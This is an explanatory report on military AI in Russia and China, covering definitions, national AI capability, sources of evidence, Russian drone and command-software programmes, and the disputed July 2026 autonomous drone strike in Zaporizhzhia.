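# Military AI in authoritarian and aggressive states: programmes, national AI capability and safety practice

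## Terms, states and sources of evidence

Military AI is artificial intelligence built or adapted for armed forces, ranging from image recognition in a drone to planning software for a general staff. Many countries work on it, but Russia, China, Iran and North Korea cause particular alarm among Western governments. When other governments fear a state, they withhold chips, money and contacts from it, some of its skilled people leave, and its rulers steer its AI sector towards war. Some of these effects weaken the country's AI, but others may well strengthen it, at least for fighting.

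Russia trails badly in general-purpose AI. Stanford University's 2024 ranking of national AI strength placed it 28th of 36 countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*. In May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads the country's AI effort, said it was looking for Chinese chips to power its chatbot, GigaChat. Yet in July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and no human had picked its final target, according to Ukrainian investigators cited in Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026).

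Russia seems to have fielded a drone that chooses its own targets, even though it has to look to various suppliers for chatbot chips. Buksha (2025), in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI*, explains this by saying that "computing power is not so important" for military applications. This is true of some kinds of military AI but not others.

### Authoritarian and aggressive

"Authoritarian" describes how rulers hold power at home, and "aggressive" describes what a state does to other states. Different bodies assign the two labels, but people who write about these four states often use them as if one implied the other.

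Indices exist for judging whether a state is authoritarian. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and sorts countries into four classes. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, with enough freedom for parties and media that the opposition could win. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of the democratic standard, and a closed autocracy has no multiparty elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China and North Korea as closed autocracies and Russia and Iran as electoral ones, so voters in all four cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The index has margins of error, and 21 countries are so close to the line between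 democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side, but none of these four is among them. The United States and Israel are classed as electoral democracies, and both have dropped out of the liberal class since 2023.

The label "authoritarian" covers 92 countries, including India, and three quarters of the world's people. Most of those governments are not invading another country, so "authoritarian" cannot substitute for "aggressive".

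"Aggression" has a legal definition that took decades to agree. Some states strongly wanted one after Suez, Hungary and Vietnam. Others thought it would restrict the organisation too much, according to the background note in the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) covers any use of armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that breaches the UN Charter. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade, letting an ally attack a third country from one's territory, and sending armed bands across a border. A state that uses force first in breach of the Charter is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto, may decide otherwise in the circumstances. The definition doesn't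 change the Charter's rules on lawful force, including self-defence.

People therefore give weight to votes in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, although its resolutions are not binding. The UN General Assembly's *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022) passed on 2 March 2022 by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Lederer and Peltz (2022) reported that only Belarus, Syria, North Korea and Eritrea sided with Russia. The Daily Aus lists China and Iran among the abstainers.

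Russia and Iran likewise accuse the United States and Israel of aggression for attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2026) called the attack a "premeditated, and unprovoked act of armed aggression" and called the two governments aggressors. Iran's foreign minister, in a letter that the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2026) summarised, cited Article 2, paragraph 4 of the UN Charter, the clause from which the 1974 drafters took most of their opening definition. China has used the word more selectively. The state news agency Xinhua wrote of "brazen aggression against a sovereign nation" in a commentary, while the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the attacks only "unacceptable", according to Al-Monitor's *China's Wang Yi says attacks on Iran 'unacceptable', urges ceasefire and talks* (2026). Wang later went further and said the attack "clearly violated international law",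 according to Ahram Online's *China FM says US-Israel attack on Iran 'clearly violated international law'*.

The United States rejects all of this. Its ambassador to the UN, Waltz (2026), invoked the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter in a letter to the Security Council. The United Nations' *Bombing of Iran and retaliatory strikes 'a grave threat to international peace'* reports that Waltz had already accused Iran of "persistent aggression" in the chamber, and that Israel's ambassador had cited necessity.

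The effects on AI depend less on who is right than on what each government believes. A government can impose export controls on its own judgement, without a finding from the Council or a war. With China, the fear is largely of a war that has not happened. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, note that Chinese military guidelines point towards Taiwan and the South China Sea.

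### Three kinds of military AI

A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and suggests options to a commander, who decides. Russia's Svod, Ukraine's Delta and the American Maven are examples. According to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Russian doctrine calls for such software to interpret sensor data and to make forecasts that give the commander scenarios and recommendations. Officers keep formal authority. Text-processing software is the least developed area, held back by immature designs and a shortage of certified programs.

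In *Andrey Zubarev*, a Gaidar Institute comment, the Moscow researcher of that name argues that AI already determines which options reach the command. He considers this a bigger risk than autonomous drones. An officer who chooses among three options selected by a program has less control over the decision than their formal authority suggests. Zubarev also calls the technology fragmented and unreliable, which makes the concern more pressing.

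Onboard AI runs on a small computer inside a drone or missile, with no link to a data centre. Armies want it because a drone that depends on satellite navigation or a radio link is lost once the enemy jams or fakes the signal. Buksha describes an alternative in which the crew loads satellite images of the area before launch. In flight, the software keeps comparing these images with the camera's view, recognises landmarks, works out where the drone is and corrects the course. Near the target, a program trained to recognise certain objects looks for a match.

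Until recently, an operator picked the target before that last step and machine vision then kept the drone locked on to it, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of a New York Times investigation, explains. A drone that selects and attacks a target after launch without further human choice is an autonomous weapon, though its hardware may be identical to that of a drone whose operator picks the target.

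General language models are the technology behind chatbots. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, takes vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Armed forces can use language models to sift documents, write code or draft plans, and the models may also be part of a decision-support system. An army can adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or use someone else's service instead of training its own model. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, told Meduza how Russian weapons developers get access to Western chatbots despite sanctions.

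### The components of national AI capability

A country's ability to build and use AI depends on its compute (the processing power available to train or run models), talent, data, capital, research and deployed systems. Even the leading countries are stronger in some of these than in others. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, and American companies produced 50 notable models to China's 30, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew on Stanford's annual AI Index. Yet in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that compiles the index. China led in scientific papers, citations, number of patents and industrial robot installations, while the United States led in higher-impact patents. The investment figures exclude state money, so they overstate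 the American lead in capital, though hardly by enough to explain the small gap between the models.

Single indicators can be more misleading for countries lower in the table. Russia has a relatively high number of data centres on Stanford HAI's world map, but a data centre may only serve websites and keep bank records. Training large models takes graphics processors (GPUs), and a Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data, carried by To Vima, found Russian imports of GPUs and other AI chips 84% below their pre-war level. The trade data miss some shipments through third countries, so the true fall is probably smaller. Russia also ranks higher for research inputs than for results. According to the Atlantic Council's article, the World Intellectual Property Organization places it twenty-eighth for human capital and research and sixty-second for the resulting knowledge and technology.

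Smuggling can supply chips for Russian drones but not the quantity a frontier model needs. Chips reach Russia through intermediaries, but "the crucial problem is buying them at scale", one specialist who keeps in touch with Russian AI experts told the Journal. A drone needs only one minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, and resellers have the Nvidia model in question even though it is not on sale in Russia, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

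A drone programme needs a lot of data and many trials. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia's best results come from dual-use firms, which sell to both civilian and military customers. These firms have larger and more varied data than closed defence plants, and they can test software in real conditions and retrain it. Ukraine has no frontier model either, yet Nadibaidze judges Russia to be behind it in military AI. Excellent language models don't imply capable drones, since a country that has them may never have flown its drones through serious jamming.

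### How outsiders learn about secret programmes

Armed forces rarely publish what their AI can do, so outsiders infer it from indirect evidence. Each kind of evidence is unreliable in a different way.

A procurement notice is an official, dated document that invites firms to bid and shows what an army wants to buy. It may include a specification and a deadline, and researchers have learned a good deal about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, from reading these notices in bulk. A notice does not show that any firm delivered, that the product worked or that a unit uses it. The most secret purchases never appear in public, so any count of notices over-represents routine purchases.

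Wreckage is harder to dispute. A camera, a chip and a missing antenna prove that somebody built and flew such a drone, and if investigators can read the code, they can learn what the software was for. Wreckage does not show how many drones of the type exist or how often they hit anything, and the side under attack collects the pieces and decides who sees them. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two Russian drones with Nvidia modules, but Meduza points out that the wreck of the one that killed people in Zaporizhzhia does not appear in the article.

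Patents and papers show which people and institutions have worked on a problem, and joint authorship shows who has worked with whom. The number of patents or papers is a poor guide to their quality, as the contrast between Chinese and American patents suggests. Results in papers usually come from a laboratory or a simulation. Work that proves important for weapons may also stop being published.

Officers and scholars debate future war in military journals. Puranen and Kukkola collected Russian and Chinese writing from January 2014 to October 2024, coded the references to AI by theme and used the themes to identify the assumptions that each country's authors share. This is good evidence of what military thinkers expect, but weaker evidence of what ministries buy. For example, while Russian theorists wrote about deciding wars through information and psychological pressure, the Russian armed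 forces kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Chinese texts may be closer to policy because the PLA and the Communist Party leadership define the official view of how warfare is changing, but for the same reason a Chinese author may only be repeating that view. The current official view is that warfare is moving towards "intelligentized warfare", in which AI speeds up sensing, decision and attack.

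Published budgets are evidence of a government's priorities, but a fall in planned spending can mean less work or more secrecy, and the budget alone doesn't show which. In 2019 the Russian government planned to spend 56.8 billion roubles of federal money on AI by 2024. Buksha reports that by 2023 the plan was 24.6 billion roubles until 2030. Buksha reads this as shrinking ambition for civilian AI but also suspects that "some expenditures are simply not advertised".

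Telegram, the messaging service on which soldiers, volunteers and weapons makers from both sides of the Ukraine war post pictures, is a fast source. Meduza's evidence that Ukrainians had found similar drones before the July strike is a link to a Telegram post. A clip can establish that an object existed, and sometimes where and when. But people post their hits but not their misses, and many of them have something to sell. State media are even more selective, because their job is to promote successes.

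Intelligence services have evidence that nobody else has, such as intercepted messages and captured documents, but they rarely show it. They also have reasons to raise alarm. The head of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), introducing its annual report, warned that reform would make Russia's armed forces more capable and in the next sentence called for continued investment in defence. The warning may be correct, and Estonia has more reason to worry than most countries, but the agency has a stake in the response. Ukrainian assessments of Russian weapons require the same caution, though physical remains of the weapons can support them.

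An admission from someone with reason to say the opposite is stronger evidence than most of the above. A study that the Russian government commissioned in 2021 found a shortage of key personnel and a weak venture capital market, according to Buksha. While Sberbank was trying to sell its AI systems abroad, one of its deputy chief executives conceded to Reuters that the first ones it offers there might be slower and less advanced than the top foreign systems. Where no such admission exists, the next best evidence is agreement between parties with opposed motives.

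### From aggression to safety practice

The suspected chain of causes begins when a state attacks another, or others come to fear that it will. Foreign governments respond with sanctions, which bar dealings with named states, firms or people, and with export controls, which forbid the sale of named goods or require a licence for it. The state's rulers mobilise, moving money, engineers and data towards weapons. Restrictions weaken some capabilities while mobilisation strengthens others, so a country can lose ground in language models while it gains in drones. Rivals have imperfect evidence of these changes, tend to assume the worst and speed up their own programmes. Developers and armed forces who believe they are in a race then have less reason to spend time on safety practice, meaning testing, limits on use, human control, incident reporting and delaying release. Any link in this chain may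 fail. Chips get past the controls, mobilisation wastes money on systems that do not work, and an army that has seen an unreliable weapon hit its own side may test the next one for longer.

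## Russia's military AI programme

Over the past five years, control of military AI in Russia has moved from a department of the defence ministry to a commission under the president. Volunteers, civilian engineers and private firms built many of the tools the army now uses, and the state took over the ones that worked.

### Who directs the programme

The defence ministry's Main Directorate of Innovative Development coordinates research, and a separate department in the ministry has handled AI since 2021, according to *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a commentary published around 2023 by the London defence institute RUSI. The ministry also has a technology park called Era, founded in 2018. Arms makers such as Kalashnikov work with universities there, and conscripts staff research units. By September 2022 the directorate had supported more than 500 projects. RUSI questions whether one ministry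 can manage a network of over 1,200 organisations, especially given widespread corruption.

Russia's national AI strategy dates from October 2019, and the government revised it in February 2024. As written, it is mostly a plan for the civilian economy, with targets such as raising companies' yearly spending on AI from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion by 2030. A presidential decree of May 2024 added the goal of "technological leadership" and singled out AI and unmanned systems. CSIS thinks this investment is highly likely to turn into military capability, because Russia has a war economy. This forecast concerns targets for 2030, and outsiders cannot see what share the armed forces will get.

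Russia's State Armament Program, the ten-year plan for new and modernised weapons, is secret, so outsiders know it only from what officials say about it. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the next version should bring AI into weapons on a large scale. Sokolov, a military analyst in Kyiv, writes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that the Kremlin settled that version, for 2027 to 2036, in late December 2025. Citing the state news agency TASS, he lists nuclear forces, air defence, space, electronic warfare and command systems among the fields that are to receive AI. The mention of nuclear forces alarms him, though an official summary doesn't show what the AI would do there, which could be anything from guiding weapons to advising on whether to launch them.

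In November 2025 Putin called for a national headquarters to get generative AI adopted in every region and industry, saying that existing working groups lacked the administrative power to do this. He also said that defence and the security services must use only Russian AI. Sokolov found it unclear what would happen to a similar headquarters that the government had set up in 2023. On 26 February 2026 a decree created the Commission under the President on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies. The commission's work covers Russian language models, computing infrastructure, electronic components, energy supply and AI law, and the decree links this work to national defence.

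This fairly small commission includes the defence minister, the director of the FSB (the domestic security service), economic officials and companies such as Yandex, the country's main internet firm. CSIS takes the membership as a sign that security agencies and favoured companies will jointly decide on large AI projects, including civilian ones. A draft AI law of March 2026 exempts defence. The think tank CNAS (2024) had already described the government as centralising AI development and forcing the civilian and military sectors to cooperate. The commission continues this approach at a higher level. It may get money and data to developers faster, but Russia's best-known successes so far came from people working without instructions from any commission.

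### Why Russia chose applied AI

In its AI strategy, the Russian government names the United States and China as the leaders and does not set out to compete with them in frontier research. It concedes that Russia has limited access to advanced computing and international science. The 2023 headquarters, attached to the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, says on its website that Russia is three to five years behind both countries in generative AI. Russian developers therefore adapt foreign open-weight models and concentrate on uses with a quick return.

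Weakness only partly explains Russia's choices in military AI. When Russia began a large military reform in 2008, its leaders worried that catching up with the West by conventional means would take too long, and they saw new technologies as a shortcut. RUSI points out that heavy losses in Ukraine have strengthened that argument. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* adds that Russian leaders believe they are competing technologically for Russia's "very survival". These motives would justify almost any military AI, but the preference for drones and machine vision comes from experience at the front.

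A deputy head of Russia's drone forces says that drones now carry out up to 80% of the army's fire missions. He has a reason to overstate the figure, but it is widely accepted that the share is large. Onboard software that can cope with jamming is therefore immediately useful. The war also provides the data needed to develop it, because drones send back enormous amounts of video and the army often learns within minutes whether an attack succeeded.

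Russian specialists rate their image and sound processing at 6 to 9 on the standard nine-point scale of technological readiness and their text processing at 1 to 3, CSIS reports. On this scale, 1 is basic research and 9 is a system proven in use. Evaluating a staff document takes longer than evaluating the result of a drone strike.

Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study from October 2026, identified 106 companies and institutions in Russian AI, of which 34 develop AI for drones, ground robots and weapon systems. Twelve universities and research institutes work on military AI. Their funding is harder to establish. The published plan for federal AI spending has shrunk, but Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy* describes a significant increase in funding for military AI research. These can both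 be true if money moved from civilian to military budgets.

### From workshop to factory

The Molniya ("Lightning") is a cheap winged attack drone designed by civilians. They were part of what Russians call the "people's VPK" (people's arms industry), the engineers and volunteers who build equipment for the war in garages and small workshops. The group built the first Molniya outside any official procurement programme, in close contact with soldiers who used it. Reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. After it proved useful, the state paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of manufacturing. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly".

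The AI in an ordinary Molniya is a simple target lock, which every mass-produced version has. Once an operator has picked a target, the software follows it by its contrast and movement, even if jamming cuts the link. The software does not identify whether the target is, for example, a tank or a tractor.

Russia launches the Molniya far more often than the Lancet, a more refined attack drone from the firm ZALA Aero, partly because the Molniya is cheaper. In September 2025 observers counted roughly 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 and 400 of the Lancet. According to CSIS, the first Molniya cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet costs around $50,000.

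Kronshtadt is a private company that depends on state contracts and makes large long-range drones, mainly the Orion. In 2021 it presented a workstation in which AI would do part of the drone operator's work, and a plan for an unmanned combat aircraft, the Grom, which would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones. The swarm would divide up tasks in flight and replace its own losses. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that another manufacturer would help to develop the swarm software, which CSIS takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempt had failed. At an arms fair in 2024 it showed a revised airframe for the Grom but gave no evidence that the aircraft was ready. Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS interviewed had never encountered such a swarm.

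The Orion saw combat, and Ukraine repeatedly shot Orions down. Ukrainian specialists who took the wrecks apart found none of the onboard computing that autonomy would require, so CSIS classes the Orion as a conventionally piloted drone with some automated help. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. It had lost a strategic investor, its debts were growing and its subcontractors were suing it.

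The two cases support a recurring claim in the literature that Russia does better when it copies what works at the front than when it commissions a breakthrough. But the comparison somewhat favours the workshops. The Orion is a large reconnaissance aircraft designed to return, while the Molniya is disposable, so air defences are a much greater problem for the Orion. The Molniya is also famous because the state chose to scale it up from among hundreds of garage projects, and a fair test would count the volunteers' failures too. The workshops offered many cheap attempts, with soldiers to judge them.

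ZALA Aero, which has structural ties to Kalashnikov, lies between these two extremes because it sells drones to energy companies and emergency services as well as to the army. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI function called "Ira", which he can switch on for the final approach and which then "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot pipeline faults and the edges of forest fires. If CSIS is right, the army's guidance software came from a product that civilian customers had helped to pay for and test.

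### Private drone schools

In 2022 the Russian army had no organised drone training, so private schools provided it. The best known is Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded that year with a small group of engineers. It now has centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. It has trained thousands of soldiers, reservists and future recruits, usually in courses of two to three months. A contract soldier in the regular system may get three weeks of training in total before going to the front.

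The schools also affect what gets built. Large numbers of students try out new equipment, and the engineers hear quickly what is wrong with it. In August 2025 the volunteer school Archangel and Kalashnikov agreed to jointly evaluate drones from independent designers and pick some for mass production.

The defence ministry copied the model in August 2024, when it set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies as both a combat unit and a training centre, staffed partly with experienced volunteer formations. Its pilots travel along the front and teach as they fight. Ukrainian units noticed that Russian tactics changed abruptly where Rubicon appeared, with attacks on the antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines that support Ukraine's drones. Sokolov adds that Rubicon locates drone operators from their control signals so that artillery can hit them, and that AI helps combine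 the data. In 2025, Rubicon became the leading formation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch of the armed forces.

Training now begins before military service. The Voin ("Warrior") Center, which the state established in May 2023, teaches schoolchildren and students in more than 20 regions, with lessons that include simulated drone attacks. It planned to start a course for future drone operators in 2026, and graduates could sign a contract with the defence ministry. The government expects to need about a million drone specialists by 2030, though most would be operators and technicians rather than AI engineers.

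CSIS argues that training decides outcomes more than hardware does. The evidence for this is mainly Ukrainian soldiers' impressions of Rubicon, which received some of Russia's best pilots as well as better training, so the effect of the training alone is hard to judge.

### Command software

Since the early 2000s Russia has wanted a single digital system to connect sensors, commanders and weapons from the general staff down to the platoon. It has written many standards for this system and adopted a Russian operating system, but it has not built the complete system. An earlier tactical-level system was tested in exercises in 2016 and was in production by 2018. In the field its data links were unreliable, units could not connect it consistently, and it was vulnerable to electronic warfare.

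Belousov announced the successor, Svod, in August 2025 as a "tactical situational awareness complex", meaning software that gives a unit a common picture of the battlefield. Work had been under way since 2024, field trials were due that autumn, and mass production was to follow. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of older projects. In October 2026 the military analyst Alexei Leonkov said that Svod was in partial use, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026). Sputnik is a state outlet, so "partial" is probably the most favourable description available.

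Russian soldiers were already using AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, to plan routes and mark targets, and Discord, a chat service for gamers, to stream drone video. In early 2025 a doctored copy of AlpineQuest spread through unofficial channels and sent users' locations and files to whoever had planted the spyware. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, and units had to bypass the block to keep using it.

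Unknown developers then produced Glaz/Groza ("Eye/Thunderstorm"), which connects drone pilots with artillery. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software sends the gunners its position and the calculated firing data. CSIS finds that this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Trial versions reached units in early 2024, and by August 2025 many drone and artillery crews used the software routinely. Here too, the state scaled up a tool after it had proved effective. Most of the gain seems to come from fast communication and ballistic calculations, and little from AI.

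In 2025 Defence Minister Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict on Ukraine. The system stores each pilot's video under a personal number, which makes it hard to invent successes and lets instructors see who is improving. The same video is used to train AI recognition software. CSIS learned some of this from a defence ministry film of Belousov visiting a command post. It warns that the film was probably propaganda, so the database may work less smoothly than it appeared to.

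Russian doctrine calls for decision-support systems that can forecast, among other things, how far an advance will get and what losses it will incur. Staff officers would welcome simpler help with documents, since they spend more than 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving them. But their software cannot yet structure such documents reliably or search them by meaning. This finding applies to Russian command systems in general, and Svod may do better or worse. CSIS expects engineers to adapt commercial language models to the job informally, much as they adapted the hikers' map.

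According to the paper, the deeper obstacle is organisational, and a better language model would not fix it. The state institutes that design command systems are good at missiles but bad at software, and they still gather users' requirements largely on paper questionnaires.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded that evening. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.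 Bubynets died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

The strike drew wide attention seven weeks later, when Kramer (2026) reported the Ukrainian investigators' findings in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The investigators had examined the remains of this drone and of other Molniyas that had hit the city, some of which had failed to explode and were nearly whole.

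The drones carried cameras but no antennas for an operator to control them. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence picked up no radio signals from any of them. The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could examine the code and the stored pictures of the terrain that the drone used to navigate. According to Meduza, they said the code listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

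The missing antennas and the radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone by radio. That alone would not make it an autonomous weapon, since a missile can fly to stored coordinates with no operator and no AI, and the camera and computer might have served only for navigation. The list of target types suggests that the software did more than navigate, because a drone that only flies to a fixed point does not need to recognise a propane tank. The investigators therefore believe that a person sent the drone to the petrol station and that the software was to pick the exact target on arrival. "Machines are making decisions to strike," Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the newspaper.

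This inference is sound about what the drone could do but weaker about what it did, because the drone hit a wall before it reached the station and no published evidence shows whether the software had already selected a tank. The three people who died were almost certainly not its target. They died because the drone flew badly and because Russia had sent it to a petrol station in a city. Autonomy still mattered, because without a link nobody could have steered the drone around the building or called off the attack.

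Most of this rests on Ukrainian evidence alone. Ukrainian officers reported the radio silence, Ukrainian experts read the code, and Ukrainian officials identified the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Ukraine also said that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports only that the Ukrainian military and its investigators believe they can prove that AI chose the final target.

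Only the claims about the hardware have support from outside Ukraine. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia looked at the reporters' photographs of the computers in two other drones and confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin module. No one outside Ukraine has published an examination of the software that may have made the drone autonomous.

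The account is probably right in outline. Ukraine has a motive to play it up, because it wants tighter controls on chips. But it would be odd for Ukraine to invent it when Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting drones in Crimea, as its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has openly said.

The strike can be called a "first" only in a narrow sense. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. CSIS had mentioned civilian casualties from another Russian drone, the V2U, some months earlier, so her claim depends on the case being documented and on the civilians having been killed rather than injured. CNN Brasil called the attack the first time that AI-run equipment had killed anyone, which is very likely wrong. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed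 an earlier case near Bakhmut, about two years before the strike, in which ten of its drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met and killed two Russian soldiers. That was a one-off test, and here too the evidence comes from one side.

### The dispute over full autonomy

In April 2026, three months before the strike, CSIS judged that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". CSIS was referring to the V2U, a drone with attack and reconnaissance versions. In October Kontur wrote that "no fully autonomous drones are known so far" and listed the V2U among the many drones with some elements of autonomy.

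The case for the V2U rests on three kinds of evidence. First, Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025, but no means of communication in those from October and November. Second, the drone has enough computing power to run software that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people. Third, observers have seen six or seven V2Us fly in formation, scatter when air defences hit one of them and then regroup. According to one report, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 when they came across a concentration of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked.

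The May incident is weaker evidence than it seems because V2Us still had modems in June and July, so an operator may have been watching in May and may have ordered the change of plan. Only the later drones certainly had no operator, and CSIS describes no comparable incident involving them. CSIS also says that its explanation of how the drones coordinate, by recognising one another on camera, is an inference from images. Kontur records no practical use of drone swarms by Russia.

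Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A V2U that has no modem and searches for a target is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The Zaporizhzhia Molniya is a borderline case. A person chose the petrol station and the software was to choose the tank, so anyone who regards the station as the target can say that a human selected it and the machine only aimed. If "fully autonomous" means that a machine runs the whole mission, including deciding where to go, no known Russian drone comes close. CSIS acknowledges this, writing that Russia has achieved "functional independence" at the front but not "comprehensive autonomy".

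Russian officials have separate words for automation and for "intellectualisation", which involves machine learning, but RUSI notes that they often use them interchangeably and that manufacturers have an interest in promoting their weapons. ZALA Aero has claimed that the Lancet can find and destroy a target without human guidance. It later credited Lancets with hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists concluded from the footage that a person had probably steered the Lancets until impact. In August 2025 a source in the arms industry told TASS that all new drone models at the front could reach the target "without operator participation". The source was describing automatic target lock, in which an operator has already chosen the target.

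In the Sputnik interview, Leonkov rejected the phrase "fully autonomous" for any Russian system, saying that only people can weigh factors such as the risk to civilians. He also said that some Russian air defence missiles engage targets automatically. He evidently doesn't consider these fully autonomous, perhaps because people decide when to switch the system on.

Kontur groups the V2U with the Lancet and other drones, most of which have target recognition and guidance for the final approach. But a Lancet's operator picks the target, whereas a drone with no link after takeoff must either have its target fixed in advance or select one itself. Either Kontur doubts that the later V2Us select their own targets, or it doesn't regard doing so as enough to make a weapon autonomous. Records from a recovered V2U showing that it had selected among several possible targets would settle whether it can.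 Until someone publishes such records, CSIS's "likely" seems the right word for whether the V2U meets the ordinary definition of an autonomous weapon.

Some specialists think the argument over whether to call the drone a "killer robot" is a distraction. Nadibaidze told Meduza that what matters about the Zaporizhzhia strike is that Russia launched a weapon over a city with nobody able to stop it.

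### Russia's justification and its distance from Ukraine

Russia publicly justifies its military AI by saying that others started first. Leonkov told the state outlet Sputnik that "the adversary helping Ukraine" was testing military AI on Russia and Iran, and Sputnik called Russia's work a tit-for-tat response to NATO's experiments. Leonkov is a commentator, not an official, but he would be unlikely to say this on a state outlet if the government objected.

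The justification explains why Russia sped up its military AI work during the war, but not why that work began. The Jamestown Foundation, which has no sympathy for the Kremlin, also writes that American AI companies helped Ukraine hold off the invasion and that this prompted Russia to hurry AI into its command systems, drones and air defences. But Russian AI has been heavily militarised from the beginning, and the sector took off just after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, according to Russia.Post. Era opened in 2018 and the ministry's AI department in 2021, both before the full-scale invasion. The justification also omits that Western AI reached the Ukrainian army on a large scale only because Russia had invaded.

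Russian experts admit that their country is behind Ukraine. Military scholars wrote in early 2025 that the Russian army still had no complete system for managing its drones, while Ukraine's Delta was already in service, which put Russia a year and a half to two years behind. This estimate covers only command software and predates both Svod and the strike database, so the gap may have narrowed. The order of events suggests that Ukraine is also ahead in autonomous attack drones, if the account of the Bakhmut test is true.

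CSIS finds that Russia often lags behind Ukraine in new ideas but rapidly spreads whatever proves effective, chiefly by building it into training. Ukraine's lead in innovation may therefore not last long. This is presumably why Nadibaidze argues that Russia trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat. The experimental drones over Zaporizhzhia were based on the Molniya, which Russia was already producing in the thousands.

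## China's military AI programme

Unlike Russia, China makes language models almost as good as the best American ones, has a huge electronics industry and spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. But those forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Russian engineers can often learn within minutes whether an attack succeeded, while Chinese engineers have to rely on exercises, simulations and footage of other countries' wars.

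### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a sequence. Mechanization brought in advanced machinery, informatization adds networks, information systems and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other emerging technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports that the PLA is now working on informatization and intelligentization at the same time. AI depends on informatization, since no program can combine a satellite image with a ship's radar track if the two systems cannot exchange data.

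Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and commands the armed forces as head of the Central Military Commission, has made intelligentization a top priority. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers, write that the PLA considers intelligentization essential to matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century.

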